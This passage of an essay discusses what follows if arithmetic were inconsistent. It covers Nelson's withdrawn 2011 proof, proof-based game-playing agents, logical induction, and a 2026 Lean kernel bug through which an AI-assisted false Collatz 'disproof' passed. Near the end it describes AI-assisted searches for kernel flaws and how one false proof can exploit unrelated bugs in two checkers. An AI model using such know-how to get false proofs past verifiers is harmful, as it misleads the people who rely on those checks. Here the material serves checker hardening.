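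Messing (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, took the lecture's subject to be how mathematics could survive an inconsistency in arithmetic. A commenter on the blog post *But WHAT is an open problem in mathematics?* (2011) connected this with Voevodsky's work on type theory, the kind of formal language that the proof checkers Coq and Agda use. On this reading, he hoped to preserve the value of individual proofs even if the theory they came from turned out to be inconsistent. Renee never considers this, and once she has her contradiction, she treats every theorem as equally worthless.

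### Nelson's five days

On 26 September, in *inconsistency of P*, Nelson (2011) told the FOM list that he was writing up a proof that PA and even a small fragment of PRA, the restricted system that Gentzen's proof starts from, were both inconsistent. He posted an outline and the beginning of a book. The next day, in a group blog post titled *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, the mathematical physicist John Baez (2011) called it a long shot but took it seriously because Nelson had done good mathematics in the past.

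The outline relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which for a number is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent theory T of the relevant kind there is a limit ℓ such that T never proves, of any particular number, that its complexity is greater than ℓ. If T did prove this of some number, a program could search through T's proofs, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the number it mentions. If that program were shorter than ℓ bits, it would print a number that T had proved no program so short can print. So ℓ has to be larger than the length of the search program, which contains a checker for T's proofs.

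Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz had recently used Chaitin's theorem in a new proof of Gödel's second theorem, modelled on the paradox of the surprise examination. In the paradox, pupils who expect a surprise test next week rule out Friday, then Thursday, and so on until no day is left. Kritchman and Raz take a list of 2^(ℓ+1) numbers. Fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs have at most ℓ bits, so at least one number on the list has complexity greater than ℓ. If there is exactly one, we can run all the short programs until they have printed every other number, and T can then prove that the remaining one has complexity greater than ℓ. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent T can't prove this, so there must be at least two such numbers. If T can prove its own consistency, we can carry out this reasoning within T and rule out exactly two in the same way, then exactly three, and so on through the whole list. T would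 then prove a contradiction, so a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

Nelson wanted to run this argument inside a theory much weaker than PA. That theory can't prove its own consistency either. But in Terence Tao's simplified account, recorded on Baez's page, it contains a sequence of restricted theories, each able to prove the previous one consistent. Nelson planned to use a new theory from the sequence for each step of the argument, and so reach the absurd conclusion without assuming that the whole theory was consistent.

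Tao's objection appeared on the blog within a day of the announcement. A search program for one rung has to include a description of that rung. The argument needs more than 2^(ℓ+1) rungs, but there are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) descriptions of ℓ bits or fewer. For at least one rung the search program is therefore longer than ℓ, and Chaitin's theorem no longer applies. Part of a theory can be more complex than the whole because "accept every proof" is a short instruction, whereas "accept proofs up to complexity 8,317,204" has to include the number.

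Nelson first replied that nobody had defined the complexity of a theory, and that his argument used a single fixed theory with a single search program. Tao answered that an unrestricted program may find a proof that lies beyond the level in question, in which case the argument does need the consistency of the whole theory. Daniel Tausk independently explained the same mistake to Nelson by e-mail. On 1 October Nelson told the list that Tao and Tausk had found "an irreparable error", thanked them and withdrew the claim. He added that the consistency of PA "remains an open problem".

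Fabrisi and Callahan find no error in Renee's proof, whereas Tao and Tausk independently found the same error in Nelson's. Their exchange with Nelson also shows that Callahan gives Renee good advice when asking about publication. Nelson had been working towards his proof for twenty-five years, and he defended the faulty step twice before he saw the problem. But he had only a plan for showing that a contradiction exists, while Renee has written out the contradiction, so nobody could dismiss it by finding a gap in a plan.

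### Why Nelson hoped for a contradiction

In *Elements*, Nelson (2015) distinguishes numerals from numbers. A numeral is a string such as SSS0, which anyone can write down. If a property holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next, three steps show that it holds for SSS0, and the same method works for any other numeral, so numerals don't need an axiom of induction. PA has such an axiom for numbers in general. Nelson thought the only reason to accept it was a prior belief in a completed infinity of numbers, which he called a religious belief.

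Nelson had the same doubt about large powers. To work out a tower of exponents, we apply the rules for exponentiation until only a numeral is left. But we can state the number of applications only by using expressions of the same kind, which he considered circular. Baez quotes an example from one of Nelson's earlier books. A typewritten page with 5,000 spaces and 80 possible symbols can be filled in 80^5000 ways, and Nelson suggested that this number may not exist.

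A contradiction in PA would have vindicated Nelson, and he had already planned what to do next. In his announcement he promised remarks on how to do modern mathematics in a consistent theory, and in *Elements* he meant to build "firm foundations" after proving the contradiction. In a 2013 project proposal he described mathematics as possibly a humble human activity of constructing patterns, some beautiful and some useful. Renee also concludes that mathematics does not describe an independent reality, but she finds this unbearable because she had built her life on the belief that it does. Nelson had never held that belief, or had given it up long before, and he didn't think beauty depended on it. He even joked, in a notice at the front of *Elements*, that "all numbers in this book are fictitious".

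Withdrawing the claim did not crush Nelson either. In an introduction to his posthumous *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015), Sarah Jones Nelson writes that he "cheerfully returned to work on it the next day". By March 2013 he was confident that he had corrected the error, but in an afterword Tao and the logician Sam Buss disagree. As far as they can reconstruct the new argument, its search program still lacks room for a number it needs, and the only alternative they can think of requires an assumption of consistency that Nelson was not entitled to make. But they think his use of the surprise examination might lead to new results about weak theories.

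### What onlookers concluded

In *What If Peano Is Inconsistent?*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2011) asked what would happen to the theorems proved in PA if PA were inconsistent. He said he would still believe Fermat's little theorem, because the RSA encryption system relies on it millions of times a day without failing. This is a more specific version of Carl's point that mathematics still works. A reader objected that, without a consistent PA, the set of natural numbers as we know it couldn't exist and the theorem wouldn't make sense. Lipton's evidence supports the theorem for the numbers that computers use, but it can't establish it for all numbers.

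In *Big News*, Steven Landsburg (2011) repeated the simplest argument for PA's consistency, that its axioms are true of the natural numbers. A reader replied that someone could have said the same about sets before Russell's paradox. Landsburg answered that nearly everyone agrees we can talk about the natural numbers, whereas sets are much harder to grasp. Frege's case gives the reader some support, because an axiom that seemed obvious to an exceptional logician was false. It also gives Landsburg some, because that axiom concerned extensions and Frege's arithmetic survived without it.

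In the LessWrong thread *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, someone asked how much the episode had changed people's confidence. One commenter, a working mathematician, now put the probability that PA is consistent at about 0.995, and at 0.99 for the standard set theory ZF. Neither figure had changed much. The commenter thought that if Nelson tries hard to find a contradiction in PA and fails, that is some evidence that none exists. But his methods might work better against set theory, and trouble following the discussion had made the commenter less sure of their own expertise. Since ZF proves everything that PA proves, the two figures imply that if ZF is inconsistent, there is an even chance that PA is too, which seems high given how much more ZF assumes.

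A failed search for a contradiction is evidence of consistency only to the extent that the search was likely to find one if it existed. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that PA is consistent, and thinks that if it weren't, Nelson would have had a one in ten chance of finding the contradiction. His failure then raises their confidence to about 99.1 per cent. If the shortest contradiction were too long for anyone to find, his failure would not be evidence either way. One failed attempt, even by someone as able as Nelson, should therefore make little difference.

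### What mathematicians would give up

Seven years before Nelson's announcement, the FOM list discussed what would happen if someone found a reasonably short proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Tennant (2004), in *Re: Disaster?*, posted that May, quotes a forecast that most mathematicians would take it seriously. They would try to find the fewest axioms and logical principles that still produce the contradiction, and then have to reject something. Some might reject classical logic, but only if another logic avoided the problem.

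Intuitionistic logic is an obvious candidate, because it is already well developed and stricter than classical logic. It doesn't include "P or not-P" as a general law, since we may be unable to prove either one. But Tennant points out that if classical arithmetic is inconsistent, so is intuitionistic arithmetic. Chow credits this result to Gödel and Gentzen, who found it independently. The proof translates each line of a classical proof into a form that an intuitionist accepts. For example, "A or B" becomes "A and B are not both false". So "P or not-P" becomes "P and not-P are not both false", which an intuitionist can prove. Equations stay the same, so a classical proof of 0 = 1 becomes an intuitionistic one.

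Tennant also doubts that relevant logic would help, because any adequate relevant logic should be able to reproduce a proof of inconsistency. His view is compatible with Meyer's results about R#, which keep a contradiction away from the equations but do not remove it. Removing it would require changing the axioms.

Frege's case fits the forecast well. The paradox needs only one direction of Law V and the assumption that every concept has an extension, and Frege went straight to Law V and changed it. Finding what to change in PA would take longer, because a proof of inconsistency might use many different instances of induction, though Nelson would have rejected induction at once.

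People would also have to be convinced that the contradiction was real. Nelson planned to write it out in full and have his own program, qea, check every line. But one of Lipton's readers expected that mathematicians faced with a machine-verified contradiction in PA would conclude that the machine was broken.

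## Reasoners that act on what a formal system proves

Mathematicians who see a machine-verified contradiction can set it aside and suspect the machine. A program that acts on every proof it finds can't do this unless somebody has programmed it to doubt such proofs. Decision theorists study an idealised version of such a program, called a proof-based agent. It has a complete description of its situation, searches a formal system for proofs about what each action leads to, and takes the action it can prove best.

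### A contradiction a million lines away

Suppose an agent has to choose between a left box that holds 10 coins and a right box that holds 5. It goes through the proofs of a system T in order of length, and alphabetically among proofs of equal length, until it finds one that ends in a sentence of this form, with x and y different:

taking the left box yields x coins, and taking the right box yields y coins.

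The reasoner then takes the box with the larger number. Let T be ordinary arithmetic plus one faulty axiom, and suppose the shortest derivation of a contradiction in T has a million lines.

Any sentence can be derived from a contradiction in two more lines, by the principle of explosion. So T has a proof of at most 1,000,002 lines that the left box yields 10 coins and the right box 5, another that the left yields none and the right a thousand, and so on for every pair of numbers. If the agent has not acted by the time it reaches these proofs, its choice depends on which of them comes first in alphabetical order.

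The agent is safer than one might expect with proofs of fewer than a million lines. Suppose the truth about the boxes has a 200-line proof. Any proof of its negation must then have at least 999,800 lines, because the two proofs together would make a contradiction, and by assumption no contradiction has a proof shorter than a million lines. The agent therefore finds the truth long before anything that conflicts with it.

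This protection gets weaker as the question gets harder. If the shortest correct proof has 600,000 lines, T may also have a 400,000-line proof that the right box holds more, in which case the agent will act on that one. The faulty axiom is a false theorem with a one-line proof. If it concerns the boxes, the agent can go wrong almost at once, without getting close to deriving a contradiction.

An agent could keep a list of its theorems and check whether each new one contradicts any of them. It would find the contradiction when it reached the longer of the two conflicting proofs, between half a million and a million lines, before explosion made every claim about the boxes provable. Capping the length of the search is simpler, but the designer would have to know how long the shortest contradiction is to choose a safe cap.

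### FairBot and the cost of caution

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, studies programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and otherwise defects.

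Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves S, each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates, which makes S true. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S, and both FairBots cooperate.

DefectBot always defects. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot and gets 0. If PA is inconsistent, it proves that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets −1. PA also proves that DefectBot defects, but FairBot never looks for that proof.

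An obvious precaution is to make FairBot cooperate only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate and does *not* also prove that it will defect. This version is safe against DefectBot, but two copies of it defect against each other, although FairBot was designed to make such copies cooperate. To prove that one of them cooperates, PA would have to prove that there is some sentence it does not prove, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem implies that PA can't do this if it is consistent, so neither copy finds the proof it needs.

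Bárász and colleagues met a similar obstacle with PrudentBot, which also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot. PA can't prove that FairBot passes this test, since FairBot passes only if PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore looks for this proof in a stronger system, PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom. This doesn't protect PrudentBot if PA is inconsistent, because the stronger system contains all of PA's axioms and would be inconsistent too.

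Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote agents as formulas of PA and proved, again assuming consistency, that two of them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent tests, in a fixed order, whether PA proves certain statements. It begins with what a commenter calls the "chicken stage", in which the agent takes any action that PA proves it will not take. In ordinary logic, "if the agent defects, it loses everything" is automatically true of an agent that never defects, so a proof that the agent won't defect would yield a worthless proof that defecting is disastrous. If PA is consistent, the chicken stage ensures that PA cannot prove the agent won't defect. If PA is inconsistent, every test succeeds and the first one decides the action. In that case both agents defect, whatever the payoffs are.

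### Degrees of belief

These programs treat a proof as final. A reasoner with degrees of belief could instead treat its system's consistency as another uncertain claim.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of theorems of a system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), and the program revises its probabilities. Each probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The paper's criterion for good reasoning is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

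Such a program comes to assign high probability to limited statements of PA's consistency. Take any computable function f, however fast it grows, and let C(n) be the sentence "PA has no contradiction of f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, the probability the program assigns to C(n) on day n approaches 1 as n increases. With f(n) = 10^n, the sentence for day 30 covers far more proofs than anyone could search. But if PA is consistent, each of these sentences is true, and PA can eventually prove it by checking the finitely many cases. A trader who bought the tickets whenever they were cheap would therefore keep making a profit, so the price has to rise.

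The program never becomes certain of Con(PA), which says that no proof in PA, of any length, reaches a contradiction. Another of the paper's theorems shows that if PA does not prove a sentence, the sentence's long-run probability is below 1, and PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent.

If PA is inconsistent, these guarantees fail. The paper defines a trader's profit by valuing the tickets under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems listed so far. Once the list contains a sentence and its negation, no assignment fits, so no trader can make any further profit and any prices meet the criterion. The guarantees don't help before then either, because they concern the long run and set no date by which the probabilities must be good.

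A program of the same kind could still reason well about PA if it relied on a weaker, consistent system. Even very weak systems can verify a finite derivation, so if PA has a contradiction, they prove that it has one. The program's probability for "PA is inconsistent" would then approach 1.

### What one may believe about PA

Gödel's second theorem also raises a problem for people. *Akrasia* is Greek for acting against one's own judgment. Andersen (2024), in *Logical Akrasia*, calls people logically akratic if they commit to a logical principle that their own theory does not endorse. Intuitionists, for example, reject "P or not-P" as a general law, but some use it when proving things about their own logic.

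Anyone who uses PA to sort truths from falsehoods relies on its consistency, since an inconsistent theory can't sort anything. But PA doesn't prove its own consistency. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom gives a one-line proof, but the user then relies on the consistency of the enlarged system, which that system can't prove, and the same problem recurs with every further addition. Andersen concludes that we must either use PA while remaining agnostic about its consistency, which would be very odd, or accept an endless series of akratic states. The intuitionist can escape by converting to classical logic, but no similar move works for PA, and the problem affects classical and non-classical logicians equally.

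Andersen restates the problem as a conflict between beliefs. Someone believes PA and Con(PA), and knows that PA doesn't prove Con(PA). The person also thinks that Con(PA) is a logical principle, and that one may believe a logical principle only if PA proves it. So they believe Con(PA) and also believe that they are forbidden to. To resolve the conflict, Andersen suggests denying either that Con(PA) is logical in the relevant sense or that the rule about permissible belief is correct. A more plausible rule might require only that our wider practice of giving reasons can justify what we rely on.

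Rejecting the original rule seems right. PA proves Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent, so the rule would allow people to believe in PA's consistency only when they were wrong. The consistency proofs that Chow surveys give ordinary mathematical reasons to believe that PA is consistent, and using assumptions that PA lacks does not weaken them.

Someone can have good reasons for a belief without being sure that they reasoned correctly. Andersen gives the example of Beth, who works through a long proof and believes its conclusion, but knows that people often make mistakes in long proofs. Some philosophers think she should stay confident if her reasoning was in fact correct, and others think she should become less confident. A third group thinks she can stay confident of the conclusion while doubting that her evidence supports it. Renee is in Beth's position until she asks Fabrisi for help. A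 check by someone else is new evidence about whether the reasoning is sound, and it is useful on any of these views. Software now often checks very long proofs, but it also makes mistakes.

### The Collatz "disproof" of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no counterexample.

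On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and accepted by the proof checker Lean. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False, which represents a contradiction in Lean, and reported the problem. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. The release notes from the same day (Lean, 2026) state that the bug could make the kernel accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem".

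To anyone relying on the program, this looked like an inconsistent theory, but de Moura stresses that the fault was in the implementation. Lean's rules require a check that its kernel had left out, so the kernel accepted a disproof with an illegal step, like the one in the schoolroom proof that 1 = 2. People writing proofs in the usual way would not have run into the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the mistake. Adding the missing check made the kernel reject the disproof. A proof of a contradiction in an inconsistent theory would have had no illegal step to reject, and repairing a theory is much harder, as Frege's failed attempt shows.

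There are separate reasons to trust Lean's type theory. Type theory began, like modern set theory, as a response to Russell's paradox. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a closely related type theory into standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that type theory would therefore give a contradiction in the set theory. Both theories assume far more than Peano arithmetic does, so even a real contradiction in Lean's theory would not by itself show that arithmetic is inconsistent.

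Mario Carneiro's project *Lean4Lean* is meant to guard against both kinds of failure by formalising Lean's theory and proving that a kernel follows it. The paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one soundness bug. The project did not catch the July bug in time. De Moura explains that Carneiro's kernel had inherited the bug from the official one, and that the verification had not yet reached that part of the code. He expects it would have found the mistake there.

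### What independent checkers added

Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. The version of nanoda it passed didn't have Lean's bug but had an unrelated one, which nanoda's developers had fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

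Two days after the fix, Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He recommends a smaller kernel instead. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, whereas systems such as HOL Light derive them from a few basic principles. The derivation takes a lot of work, but a mistake in it can't introduce a contradiction.

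Paulson's challenge was soon answered. On 1 August de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. But Lean (2026) reported in its release notes of 21 August that nanoda had accepted a false proof based on one bug, though it had rejected two others that an OpenAI agent had built from a different bug.

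A second checker is therefore useful but can't guarantee that a proof is correct. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply when someone is looking for weaknesses, because they can write a single false proof that uses unrelated mistakes in both programs. AI systems make this search much easier.

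By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking code, but not in the compiler that turns the code into a working program, so the developers also produced a version in another language with a different compiler.

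Checking a proof with however many kernels cannot show whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false, because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. Other misstatements are true but weaker than the intended theorem, and a correct proof of one can pass every checker.

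### Choosing a response

When a system yields a contradiction, the first step is to check the derivation with separate, up-to-date software. This is quick. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Lean's main mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. If a checker finds an illegal step, the developers can repair the faulty program and recheck the theorems it had accepted. If every step is legal, more checkers won't help, since even a perfect checker would accept the contradiction.

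Until the cause is known, a program that acts on proofs should stop acting on new ones and fall back on a default action that its designers chose without relying on the suspect system. FairBot already defects by default. The agent with the two boxes loses at most 10 coins by stopping, but where doing nothing is dangerous, the choice of default can matter as much as any decision the program would have based on a proof.

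If the fault does lie in the theory, a paraconsistent logic may isolate it, letting an agent keep reasoning about the boxes despite a contradiction about something unrelated. But if the system proved both that the left box holds more and that the right box does, the agent would need some other rule for choosing between them.

Switching to a weaker system removes the contradiction if the derivation uses an axiom or rule that the weaker system lacks. In the example, the agent could drop T's faulty axiom and keep its 200-line proof about the boxes. If a program relied on PA but mostly did calculations, its designers could switch it to PRA, unless the contradiction arose there too, as Nelson believed his did.
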